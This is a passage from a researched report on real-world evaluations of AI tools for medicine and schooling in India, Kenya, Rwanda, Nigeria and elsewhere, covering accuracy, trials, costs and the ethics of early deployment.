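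These results warrant some caution. Several of the researchers worked for Google, and the sample included only images on which all three graders agreed, which leaves out the hardest ones. The developers had also trained the system partly on images from Indian hospitals, so Indian data was not entirely new to it. This last point supports collecting local data and doesn't count against the system.

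The scale of use in India is also relevant to who is tested first. Brant and colleagues found only 3,440 recorded eye screenings by any approved AI between 2019 and 2023 in a database covering 107 million American patients. A critic could conclude that Indians were the test population, although India has a greater shortage of eye doctors than the United States, Aravind chose to be a partner, and the checks on performance after launch were, as far as Brant and colleagues know, the first on this scale for any approved AI in eye care.

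The programme is still growing. In *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings*, Wang (2025) announced that Google would license the system to Perceptra to support about a million free screenings in Thailand over ten years. Hassidim and Chou (2026) reported in *Google Research at The Check Up* that the system had carried out more than a million screenings across India, Thailand and Australia by March 2026. This total does not show how many people were treated or had their sight saved.

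An AI model also transferred successfully to Zambia, where it detected retinopathy about as well as human graders did, according to the review of African studies in *Impact of artificial intelligence and digital technology-based diagnostic tools*.

### Cameras, light and cataracts

The success of one retinal system does not mean that another will work. For *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues invited five companies, four of them Indian, to have their software tested on photographs from a low-cost camera in north Indian public clinics. One company declined. A system with US approval left the study after early results showed it flagged too many healthy eyes. The other three had sensitivities between about 60% and 98% and specificities between 14% and 96%. The worst reported disease in 446 of 500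 eyes, whereas human graders found it in 133.

The researchers tested the best of the three systems at a community health centre in Punjab, after its developer had spent four months improving it. The published results give a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 64.7% for detecting any retinopathy, but these figures appear to be swapped. The system flagged 124 eyes and the graders found disease in 189, so it can't have caught nearly all of them. The counts fit a sensitivity of 64.7%, in which case the system missed about a third of the affected eyes. It did better on disease serious enough to refer, catching 79%, but it found only about a quarter of the eyes with swelling at the centre of the retina, which can require urgent treatment.

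Cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye, caused another problem. Graders rejected 50 images as unreadable, 21 of them involving cataracts, while the software accepted almost every image. Software this lenient may report a patient's retina as healthy even though a clouded lens obscures it. Google's system in Thailand had been too strict about image quality, which sends people on needless journeys.

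Simple changes fixed many of the image problems. At first, poor lighting and power problems made 26% of images unreadable. After the team darkened a room by sealing its windows, reinforced the equipment and adjusted the seating, 95.6% of images were readable. The operator also improved with practice. Agreement between the software and the graders about image quality, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0 in February to 0.74 in June. A pilot that ended in March would therefore have made the system look much worse than one that began in June.

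Equipment has the same effect in ultrasound, though correcting for it may take little local data. In *Generalisability of fetal ultrasound deep learning models to low-resource imaging settings* (2023), Sendra-Balcells and colleagues trained a model on 1,792 patients in Spain to recognise the standard views of a fetus, such as the head or the thigh bone, which a clinician must capture before measuring anything. They tested it on 1,008 patients in Denmark. They then adjusted it for centres in Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Malawi and Uganda, where the scanners were often less advanced, using images from only 25 patients per centre. After this adjustment, its average sensitivity at the African centres was 92%.

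The result suggests that a health ministry does not need to collect thousands of scans before using a foreign model. Still, 25 patients per country are too few to reveal rare errors, and recognising a view of the fetus is much easier than judging whether the fetus is healthy.

### Language and connectivity

LLMs face a different kind of shift, in language. Their training text is mostly in English and a few other widely written languages, while their users may write in Yoruba or mix Swahili with English. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 56 LLMs on medical questions in 12 languages. They translated existing questions, mostly in English or Spanish, with AI and had doctors who spoke each language check samples. Nearly all the models did markedly worse in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu than in the original language. The best model averaged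 about 77% across all the languages.

Yang and colleagues also found that extra medical training in these languages raised small models' accuracy by nearly 40% on average relative to the untrained versions, and more than tripled it in some cases. This is consistent with the PROMPTS team's decision in Kenya to train its own model instead of waiting for commercial ones. The gaps may well be narrower in the best systems of late 2026, because Yang and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier and ran GPT-5 at its minimum reasoning setting.

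These tests mostly measure whether a model can answer the same exam question in another language. They don't show whether it understands a worried mother who misspells words and describes symptoms indirectly, or whether it knows which medicines the local clinic stocks. Yang and colleagues tried 30 more open-ended health questions in six languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. The gaps remained, but 30 questions are too few for a precise estimate.

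*Multilinguality at the Edge* (Miranda, Hu et al., 2026), a survey of 232 papers, points out that countries with many languages, such as Nigeria, Chad and Papua New Guinea, often have the least internet use. Clinics there would benefit most from a model that runs offline on a phone. But a phone typically has 6–12 gigabytes of memory, which limits it to small models, and these lose more of their ability in less common languages than large models do. A rural health worker may therefore have to choose between a good model that is often unreachable and a poor one that works offline.

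Some people may be unable to afford the phone itself, since a basic smartphone can cost the poorest fifth of people in these regions up to 48% of a month's income. A project can avoid some of this problem by giving devices to health workers instead of relying on patients to own them, or by using text messages.

### Culture and local prejudice

A reply can be medically correct and in good Swahili but still fail to persuade. *Lessons from Nigeria and Kenya on Digital Colonialism in AI Health Messaging* (Addie and McNealy, 2025) compared 80 messages about vaccines and maternal health from health ministries and local organisations with 40 produced by ChatGPT and a World Health Organization (WHO) chatbot. The AI messages sometimes used local metaphors but often contained language errors or missed the context. The WHO chatbot's messages were accurate but flat, while ChatGPT's were livelier but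 sometimes culturally out of place.

The human campaigns were more accurate, but they too drew little on community knowledge and tended to rely on the authority of doctors. Addie and McNealy conclude that neither kind was both accurate and culturally convincing. They assessed the messages but did not measure whether readers went on to get vaccinated, so a ministry cannot learn from their study which kind works better.

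Prejudice is a more serious cultural failure, and testers from elsewhere may not recognise it. For this reason, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence organised the exercise behind Chowdhury's imagined Malaysian tutor, a red-teaming challenge held in late 2024. In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Fifty-four specialists in fields such as language and culture met in Singapore, representing nine countries: China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. More than 300 other people took part online. They questioned four LLMs, made by Anthropic, Meta, Cohere and the national programme AI Singapore, in English and in their own languages. Their questions were meant to resemble everyday use, not technical attacks.

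The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how AI models stereotyped people by gender, ethnicity, religion, social class and region, for example by casting women as carers and men as breadwinners. Many of the stereotypes were specific to one country, so a test written in the United States would probably not have covered them. They appeared in English as well as in Asian languages, which means a school that teaches in English could encounter them too.

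The exercise was designed to find biased answers, and participants chose questions they expected to produce them. The number of successes therefore does not show how many of a school's pupils would see such an answer. The models tested are also several generations old. The method is still useful, because a team of local teachers could repeat it on a new tutor in a few days.

### After the screen: staff and referrals

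A correct result helps a patient only if somebody acts on it. In the Punjab study, the team referred 64 people and tried to telephone them a month later. It reached 28, of whom only nine, about a third, had followed the advice. Five of the nine had gone to a facility that offered no eye care. Eleven people said they had been busy with the harvest. The team did not reach the other 36, so more than nine of the 64 may have followed the advice.

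How quickly patients get a result makes some difference to whether they attend a referral. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* summarises a Rwandan trial of AI eye screening in which 275 patients who needed a referral were told either immediately by the AI or later, after a human had graded the images. Attendance was 51.5% among those told immediately and 39.6% among those told later, so almost half did not go even with an immediate result. The AI's advantage here was speed, and a clinic with a slow connection could lose it.

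Weak follow-up also occurs in rich countries. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes a trial among young people with diabetes in which 64% of those with an abnormal AI result went on to see an eye doctor, compared with 22% after conventional referral. But a patient in a rich country who ignores a referral can usually change their mind and book an appointment the next month. In northern Tanzania, where *Implementing an artificial intelligence system into a diabetic eye screening programme* reports very few specialist eye-care staff, there may be no appointment available.

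### Which of these failures better models will fix

Stronger models are likely to fix much of the language problem. Larger models performed better in Yang and colleagues' tests, and extra training helped most where initial performance was lowest. Gaps in medical knowledge should also shrink, at least for documented facts. But even a stronger model will lack current local information, such as which drugs a clinic has run out of, unless someone provides it.

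Better accuracy can also offset a low disease rate. Where 1% of people have the disease, raising the specificity of the system in the earlier example from 95% to 99.5% would increase the share of positive results that are correct from about 15% to 65%. Clinics can get a similar improvement without new software by screening only people at higher risk.

A better model might solve part of the image-quality problem. In the Indian sample, Google's system rejected 947 images as unreadable for retinopathy, while the ophthalmologists rejected 596. At least 351 of the system's rejections, or 37%, were therefore images that a human expert could read. For most of the rest, the clinic probably needs a darker room, a better camera or drops to widen the pupil, because no model can find a lesion that the photograph does not show.

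Better models will not fix missing equipment, unreliable electricity or a lack of specialists. *Next-Billion AI Index* (Rawat, He and colleagues, including Chowdhury, 2026) proposes rating AI systems on affordability, reliability under weak infrastructure and fit with local needs, as well as on ability. The index is meant to check the preconditions for usefulness. According to the paper, only an evaluation with local people can establish whether a system is useful in a given place.

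Better detection can even worsen a shortage of specialists. If a district has 10,000 people with diabetes and 3.7% have severe retinopathy, as in the Indian sample, a perfect system would refer 370 people. If the only eye surgeon within reach can treat 100 a year, the other 270 join a waiting list while their sight gets worse. The district would save more sight by paying for a second surgeon than by buying a more accurate model.

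## What controlled studies in clinics and schools have found

Most of the eye-screening studies tested whether software read photographs correctly. Finding out whether patients end up better off requires a controlled study, which compares people who get a new tool with similar people who do not. Researchers use the second group to estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the first group without the tool.

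The result also depends on whether researchers measure what staff do (process measures), such as ordering the right test, or what happens to patients (outcomes), such as whether they recover. Process measures are easier to collect because every visit provides some, whereas hospital admissions and deaths are rare. AI Consult, an LLM assistant in Kenyan clinics, improved several process measures, but a trial with nearly 10,000 patients did not show that it improved outcomes.

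### How AI Consult works

Penda Health, a social enterprise, runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi for people on low and middle incomes. Most patients see clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe independently after three years of training and a supervised year of practice.

AI Consult checks their work in the background as they type notes into the patient's electronic record as usual. Whenever an officer leaves one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines), the software sends what she has entered so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model's instructions include a summary of Kenyan guidelines and sample cases. Within about three seconds it returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell means there is advice, which the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that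 she has to acknowledge before continuing, though she can still keep her original decision.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes one such alert. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow box prompted her to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds about half of the tool's suggestions helpful and says the rest are seldom wrong.

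An earlier version, which officers had to start by clicking a button, went live in February 2024. Penda's own quality team checked 100 early cases and found no harmful advice. Officers then used the tool in 36,670 consultations between July and September 2024, before anyone had run a trial. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30 Kenyan doctors later reviewed 1,469 of these consultations. They judged that the model had given actively harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%), and that 67 of the harmful recommendations were at least partly included in the final record. Follow-up found no patient harmed as a result.

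If 7.8% of outputs were harmful, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 100 would be less than one in a thousand. Penda's team and the later reviewers were therefore probably applying different standards. The later standard may have been stricter, since many of the "major" concerns were cases where the model had endorsed an officer's existing mistake. More worryingly, officers acted on 58% of the harmful recommendations but only 22% of the beneficial ones.

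### The 2025 study of clinical errors

Penda introduced the colour-coded version in January 2025 and gave it to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, graded the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used the tool. In the main study period, officers with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis, 13% fewer in treatment, 32% fewer in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in choosing tests.

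These are relative reductions. The researchers calculated that the tool prevented one treatment error in every 13.9 visits, which implies that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to about 49%. That is a useful gain, but the graders still found treatment errors in nearly half of the visits.

The tool had little effect until managers pushed officers to use it. In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were too small to distinguish from chance. Penda then sped up the software, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to coach the others, and showed officers how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. The result is therefore evidence for the software and the coaching together, and a clinic that installs only the software should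 expect a smaller benefit.

The graders also saw only the written record. By the end of the study, officers with the tool were writing notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. Two doctors who graded the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that agreement was only fair, but this should affect both groups about equally.

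When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose officers had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer. Patients' own reports can also be misleading. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones, perhaps because they had wanted the inappropriate ones.

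Korom and colleagues classed the study as quality improvement because Penda was introducing the tool anyway and they analysed records it already collected. The study still went through more review than quality improvement usually requires, with approval from the ethics committee of Amref Health Africa, the health ministry, Kenya's digital health agency and Nairobi County. The ethics committee accepted patients' general consent to research on their records, so the researchers did not need separate consent for this study.

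OpenAI paid for the study, chose the graders and employed seven of the 18 authors. The random assignment and blind grading limit how far this could have biased the result, but a test by people without a stake in the model was still needed. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital who also works on AI projects, made a similar point after the safety review came out. In *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* (2026), he warned against "premature celebration" of the error figures.

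### The randomised trial

That test began four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in Nature Medicine in 2026, describes the trial, which randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The patients gave written consent but did not know whether their officer had AI Consult.

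The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned hospital care, missed diagnoses, wrong prescriptions and death. Interviewers phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Six Kenyan family doctors, who did not know which officers had the tool, decided which events counted as failures.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure (patients whose treatment failed divided by those whose treatment did not) were an estimated 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase, or from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

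The unadjusted figures slightly favour the officers without the tool, while the adjusted figure favours those with it. The likely reason is that the two groups of patients came from different clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 of the patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures are more common at some clinics, perhaps because the patients are sicker, an uneven split can reverse the overall result. Invented figures show how:

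| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 failures in 3,000 (3%) | 40 in 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 in 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 in 3,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics together | 98 in 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 in 4,000 (1.75%) |

In this example the tool does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients are at the clinic where failures are common. Adjustment in effect compares patients within the same clinic and also allows for differences between individual officers, so the adjusted figure is the better guide, though it depends on a statistical model and on fewer than 200 failures. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, which makes this agreement weaker support than the count suggests.

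Michigan Public reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. The 23% is the decrease in adjusted odds, and a reader could easily miss that more patients in the AI group had a treatment failure.

The clearest improvements were in the notes. Doctors reviewed 2,000 records for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness, and the odds of a higher rating were about 1.7 times as high when the officer had the tool. But the tool made no clear difference to several specific decisions. Officers with the tool gave antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients, compared with 79% for officers without it. The two groups were also similar in malaria prescriptions, new diagnoses of high blood pressure and detection of malnutrition. These comparisons involved far fewer patients and could have missed a modest effect. Officers could copy the model's suggestions into their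 notes, so the records may have improved more than the care.

The reviewers also examined 1,000 of the model's red alerts. They rated 918 as safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, including 11 in the worst category. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and partly in 573. The reviewers thought the officer's response was justified in only 284.

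The trial recorded 27 hospital admissions and six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. Fourteen patients in the AI group died or went to hospital, compared with 17 in the other group. These results are reassuring about common harms, but they cannot rule out a serious harm to one patient in 2,000, which would mean 200 people a year at Penda's 400,000 annual visits.

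Running the model cost about $0.04 per patient, or $16,000 a year for all of Penda's visits. Patients in the AI group spent about $0.15 less on antibiotics, after adjustment. That saving is larger than the model's fees, but the fees don't include the cost of building the software, maintaining it and coaching staff. Longer visits are less of a concern than they were in the first study, where visits took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. In the trial, the median visit took 11 minutes in both groups.

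### Why fewer errors may not mean fewer failures

Many people who visit a primary care clinic would get better whatever the officer did. If an officer prescribes an antibiotic for a cold, graders will record an error, but the patient will still recover within the week. Alastair Denniston, who co-authored the trial, argues in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that, for this reason, even a real improvement in clinical reasoning may produce only small changes in outcomes.

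The first study implies about 72 fewer treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one treatment error in 100 causes a failure within two weeks, the tool would prevent about 0.7 failures per 1,000 patients, against a background of about 20. The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of failures, but not a reduction as small as 0.7 per 1,000. Bilal Mateen, its senior author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

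A 14-day follow-up would also miss some benefits. Treating high blood pressure may prevent a stroke in ten years, and avoiding an unnecessary antibiotic slows the spread of resistant bacteria, which mostly helps other people. However, a correct treatment plan does nothing for a patient who cannot afford the medicine.

The lack of a clear effect on outcomes is therefore not evidence that AI Consult is useless. But a ministry deciding whether to buy it should not treat a 13% reduction in treatment errors as a 13% reduction in illness. Penda may also be an unusual place to test the tool, because it already audited its clinicians regularly and simple computerised reminders had earlier helped raise adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. A poorly supervised rural clinic has more errors to prevent, but may lack the electronic records, medicines and managers that the tool depends on.

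### Newer models

GPT-4o was an ageing model by the time the trial appeared. The much stronger models now available would probably give fewer unsafe recommendations, but they would not by themselves make officers act on good advice or make failures common enough to measure.

Published research is still limited. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4.1, o3 and three other models with Kenyan clinicians, but on 507 written cases instead of patients. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) tested a Kenyan-built tool for newborn care in two public facilities. This was a useful step beyond private clinics, but it was an early-stage evaluation, not a randomised trial. *Evaluating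 Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026), a Nigerian study published in November 2026, used ChatGPT-3.5, a model from 2022. If a trial takes a year to run and another to publish, the model it tested will always be old by the time the results appear, so clinics also need quick checks that they can repeat whenever the model changes.

### AI Consult and the three conditions

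It is hard to show that the trial met the first condition of arbitrage, weaker safeguards than at home. Amref's ethics committee, two county governments and Kenya's national science commission authorised the trial. An independent board reviewed safety and could recommend stopping it, although the researchers had set no formal stopping rule for effectiveness. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the product was outside its remit, so nobody assessed it as a device. That may be a gap, but the trial's other protections were close to those expected in a rich country.

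The 2024 version is a more doubtful case. Officers used it in tens of thousands of consultations on the basis of an internal audit of 100 cases. But Penda is a Kenyan organisation treating Kenyan patients, so "weaker than at home" applies only if OpenAI counts as the developer.

OpenAI learned from the studies, which meets the second condition. It helped analyse the first study and gained evidence from real clinics six months before it announced Horizon 1000. The studies do not report that it trained models on the patients' records. Others learned as well. Kenyan researchers led the trial and published the model's full instructions so that other clinics can copy them. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design, analysis or publication. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial and PATH sponsored it.

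The third condition is partly met. Any bad advice would have harmed patients, and because officers kept full responsibility for their decisions, legal blame would probably have fallen on them or Penda before OpenAI. The benefits were mostly local but modest. Decisions were rated better and prescriptions were slightly cheaper. Penda gained a tool it wanted, and two Penda employees who co-wrote the study hold stock options in the company. When PATH (2025) announced the trial, Kenya's health minister welcomed it and said she looked forward to evidence that would guide responsible adoption. On balance, the trial does not fit the idea of arbitrage well. A stricter sequence would have put the independent safety review before the 36,670 consultations.

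### Two studies in Rwanda

Rwandan community health workers have little training and see many patients with no doctor nearby. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared five LLMs with local clinicians on questions these workers ask. For the study, 101 workers recorded questions in Kinyarwanda about typical patients, and nurses accepted 5,609 of them. Rwandan general practitioners and senior nurses answered most of these, as did the LLMs. Six experienced doctors then graded the answers to a sample of 506 questions on 11 measures, such as accuracy and risk of harm.

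The best models, Gemini-2 and GPT-4o, averaged about 4.5 out of 5. Gemini-2 beat the general practitioners by 0.83 points on average. The four models that could work in Kinyarwanda scored only 0.15 points lower in that language and still outscored the clinicians. An LLM answer cost less than half a cent, while the researchers paid clinicians $3.80 to $5.43 per answer, which was probably above the usual rate.

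This is strong evidence that the models had enough knowledge to help, but it is less direct evidence about patient outcomes than the first AI Consult study, because no patient received the advice. The graders seem to have preferred the models' long, orderly answers. Clinicians scored well for leaving out irrelevant material and poorly for omitting important information, as one would expect from busy people writing short replies. The nurses had also rejected 1,534 questions, about a fifth of the total, for faults such as missing details or poor audio. A working service would receive those questions too, and a good adviser would ask the health worker for the missing details.

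The nurses, translators and doctors were paid, while the health workers received smartphones and travel costs but no pay for their time. In return, the researchers gave the full dataset to the Rwanda Biomedical Centre, a government body that can ask outsiders for something of fair value before granting access. This is a practical way to keep some of the value of local data in the country. A future service should be compared with what health workers use now. Menon and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, describe the current system as a national decision procedure with fixed questions and answers, which 1,500 workers had on a smartphone app by December 2024.

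Software that follows fixed rules instead of using an LLM can be effective. In *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing*, Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues (2026) tested ePOCT+, a tablet program that leads nurses step by step through the examination of a sick child. Nurses use it with a blood-oxygen monitor and quick blood tests, one of which helps to show whether a child needs antibiotics. Sixteen Rwandan health centres used ePOCT+ from the start, and another 16 gave their usual care for five months before adopting it. The researchers analysed 47,822 new consultations.

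Nurses prescribed antibiotics in 70.5% of completed consultations under usual care and 24.5% with the program. They did not complete the electronic record in about 30% of consultations, but even if every child in those consultations received an antibiotic, the rate still fell from 80% to 43%. Prescribing is a process measure, but reducing it is close to a goal in itself because unnecessary antibiotics breed resistance. It still matters whether children did worse without them. By day seven, 14.0% of children in the program's centres had not improved or had gone to hospital without a referral, compared with 12.8% under usual care. The adjusted difference was within the limit the researchers had set in advance.

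Unreferred hospital admissions and deaths were rare, but after adjustment they were nearly twice as common in the centres that started with the program (0.66% against 0.36%). Kulinkina and colleagues suspect that those centres had sicker children to begin with. They note that among completed consultations, these outcomes did not rise significantly in the second group of centres after it adopted the program. But the estimate there was still an increase, and total hospital admissions rose by about a third when the researchers included incomplete consultations. Because they did not assign centres at random, they cannot determine whether the program caused the difference.

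In a more reassuring randomised trial of 44,306 children in Tanzania, the same program cut the likelihood of an antibiotic prescription almost threefold without increasing treatment failures (Tan, Kavishe and colleagues, 2024, *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care*).

ePOCT+ changed prescribing far more than AI Consult did. The comparison is not a fair contest between rules and LLMs, because ePOCT+ added blood tests and mentoring and covered only children. It does suggest that a nurse who is unsure whether a fever needs an antibiotic may benefit more from a test result than from further advice.

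### AI tutoring in Edo State, Nigeria

Test scores measure pupils' learning more directly than the quality of clinical notes measures patients' health. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a World Bank tutoring programme in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. About half of the eligible first-year senior pupils, who are typically 15, asked to join, and a lottery decided who could. Those chosen were offered twelve 90-minute after-school sessions over six weeks in 2024. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, then based on GPT-4, using prompts that told it to teach instead of just giving answers. Teachers supervised but did not give lessons.

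Pupils who won the lottery scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the final test, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 62nd percentile. That test included questions on digital skills and AI, which the other pupils had less chance to learn. In English alone, the gain was about 0.23. The most convincing result is a gain of 0.21 on the school's regular English exam, because it covered the whole year's work, not just the sessions' topics.

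The programme became known for producing "1.5 to 2 years" of learning in six weeks. This conversion depends on how much pupils normally learn at these schools as well as on the chatbot's effect, and it implies that an ordinary year there adds no more than about 0.2 standard deviations. De Simone and colleagues also estimate that a full year of sessions could add 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations, but they assume that the six-week trend would continue in a straight line, and pupils may learn less from later sessions than from early ones.

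Girls gained more than boys, which made up for their lower starting scores. Pupils who were already doing well or came from better-off homes also gained more, so a larger programme could widen those gaps. Although the schools all had computer labs, power cuts and internet failures interrupted sessions. De Simone and colleagues cite a Turkish experiment in which pupils who relied too heavily on an LLM learned less, so the prompts and the teachers may have mattered as much as the model.

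The study looks like a weak example of innovation arbitrage. Parents signed consent forms, the Mastercard Foundation provided funding, and Microsoft already offered the product free to the public. De Simone and colleagues have since released a package that lets others rerun their analysis.

The main uncertainty is what caused the gain. Winning pupils could attend up to 18 extra hours of supervised English and the others did not, so the result combines the effects of the chatbot with those of more time and attention. In India, Kenya, Ghana and Zambia, programmes that teach pupils at their actual level have raised learning without a chatbot. A trial that gave a third group the same 18 hours with a teacher and no AI would show how much the software added.

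## Whether an unfinished system is better than none

The main defence of releasing AI early in poorer countries is that an imperfect system may be better than nothing for people with no doctor or tutor, who go without help while developers improve it. Some of the people who make this argument come from those countries. In *Researchers in Africa are using AI*, Chukwudi Anthony Okolue, a Nigerian-trained pharmacist who now works partly on AI marketing in Chicago, notes that sub-Saharan Africa has 24% of the world's disease burden but only 3% of its health workers. By his figures, Nigeria has one pathologist for every 500,000 people, against a world average of one for every 25,000. Mlindi Mashologu, a senior official in South Africa's communications department, argues in Compiler that AI will let governments "deliver more with less".

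Okolue's conditions are that regulators keep pace, some data stays in the country, and national insurance replaces what he calls "perpetual donor pilots". Mashologu's are that governments disclose how algorithms reach decisions and audit them.

Delay can do harm that nobody notices, because a tutor that never reaches a school won't make the news as one that gives wrong answers might. *Cutting Through the Noise*, a blog post from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, suggests that the greater loss may come from "the beneficial products that do not get created". It cites an AI tutor in Ghana whose pupils gained the equivalent of a year's schooling at a fraction of the usual cost.

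The same post suggests that it is often wrong to compare an unfinished system with having nothing. In a survey of Indian students who use educational technology, 67% used WhatsApp, which now includes a general chatbot, and only 6% relied on specialised learning tools. A pupil with no tutor may already be asking a chatbot to do their homework. This strengthens the case for releasing a purpose-built tutor with some faults, but evaluators should then compare the tutor with what pupils do now.

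### An invented example with three options

Suppose that a disease harms 100 of every 1,000 patients in a district because nobody diagnoses it in time. An AI system would catch some of these cases, but it would also lead nurses to give some healthy people the wrong treatment. The figures are invented:

| | Cases missed | People wrongly treated | Total harmed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 100 | 0 | 100 |
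| Release now | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Release after local testing, with monitoring | 70 | 4 | 74 |

Releasing the system now is better than doing nothing, since it prevents 20 harms and causes 10. But 16 more people come to harm than would with the tested version. A developer can therefore truthfully say that its product helped the district, even though critics are right that the district could have had something much better.

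The table leaves out the time that testing takes. Suppose that the district has 1,000 such patients a month. Each month of waiting costs 10 people, because 100 come to harm instead of 90, while each month of using the tested version spares 16. If T is the whole period in months and testing takes the first d of them, testing first does less harm when:

**100d + 74(T − d) < 90T, which means d < (16 ÷ 26) × T, or about 0.62T**

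Over two years, testing the system before release reduces harm only if the testing takes less than about 15 months. If testing takes six months, 1,932 people come to harm, compared with 2,160 if the developer releases the system at once. If testing takes 18 months, the total is 2,244. In an outbreak that lasts only six months, testing for longer than about 3.7 months harms more people than immediate release.

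Waiting is also harder to justify when the untested version is already good. If that version harmed 78 people per 1,000 instead of 90, waiting for the tested version would be worthwhile over two years only if the wait were shorter than four months.

A developer could also release the system now and test it in use. If the developer fixed the faults after six months, 1,872 people would come to harm over the two years, fewer than under any of the other plans. This is probably the best argument for early release, but it depends on the developer making the repairs. With these figures, releasing first leads to less expected harm than six months of prior testing only if the chance of repair is above 79%. The prize-winning teams that Chowdhury describes leave such repairs until after launch, and may be less likely than that to make them.

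These sums also assume that the untested version is known to harm 90 people per 1,000. If it led nurses to wrongly treat 25 healthy people instead of 10, the total harmed would be 105, and the district would be better off without it. The claim that an untested system is better than nothing therefore needs evidence. A small pilot can provide it while exposing few patients to the system, and a silent test like PATH's in Rwanda exposes none.

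### The AZT trials

Doctors had a similar argument in 1997 about the drug AZT. Three years earlier, researchers had shown that a long course for pregnant women with HIV cut the share of infants who caught the virus from 25.5% to 8.3% (Bayer, *Racist exploitation or exploitation of racism?*). *Time* put the cost of the long course at about $1,000 per mother, far more than most poor countries could pay, and reported that 1,000 newborns in those countries were catching HIV every day. A short course late in pregnancy would cost only $50 (*The Wilson Quarterly*, *Tuskegee Redux?*). Researchers tested short courses on some 17,000 women, mostly in southern Africa and Thailand, and generally gave the comparison group a placebo. The American government helped fund at least nine of the trials, and other governments and the UN's AIDS programme paid for six more (*Clinical trials in developing countries*,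 1998).

Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, of the consumer group Public Citizen, objected that the researchers were withholding a treatment that worked. In The University Record's *Placebo-controlled trials on human subjects in developing countries draw criticism*, Lurie says the useful question was whether a cheaper course would keep most of the long course's benefit, and that researchers should have compared the two.

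In *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World*, an editorial in the New England Journal of Medicine, Angell (1997) took the same side, arguing that researchers may use a placebo only when no treatment is known to work. She likened the AZT trials to the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed 412 poor Black men with syphilis for decades without treating them, even after penicillin became available. She saw defenders of both studies making the same excuse, that the participants would have gone untreated anyway. If the rates from the original AZT trial held elsewhere, giving 1,000 women a placebo instead of the long course would lead to about 172 more infants with HIV.

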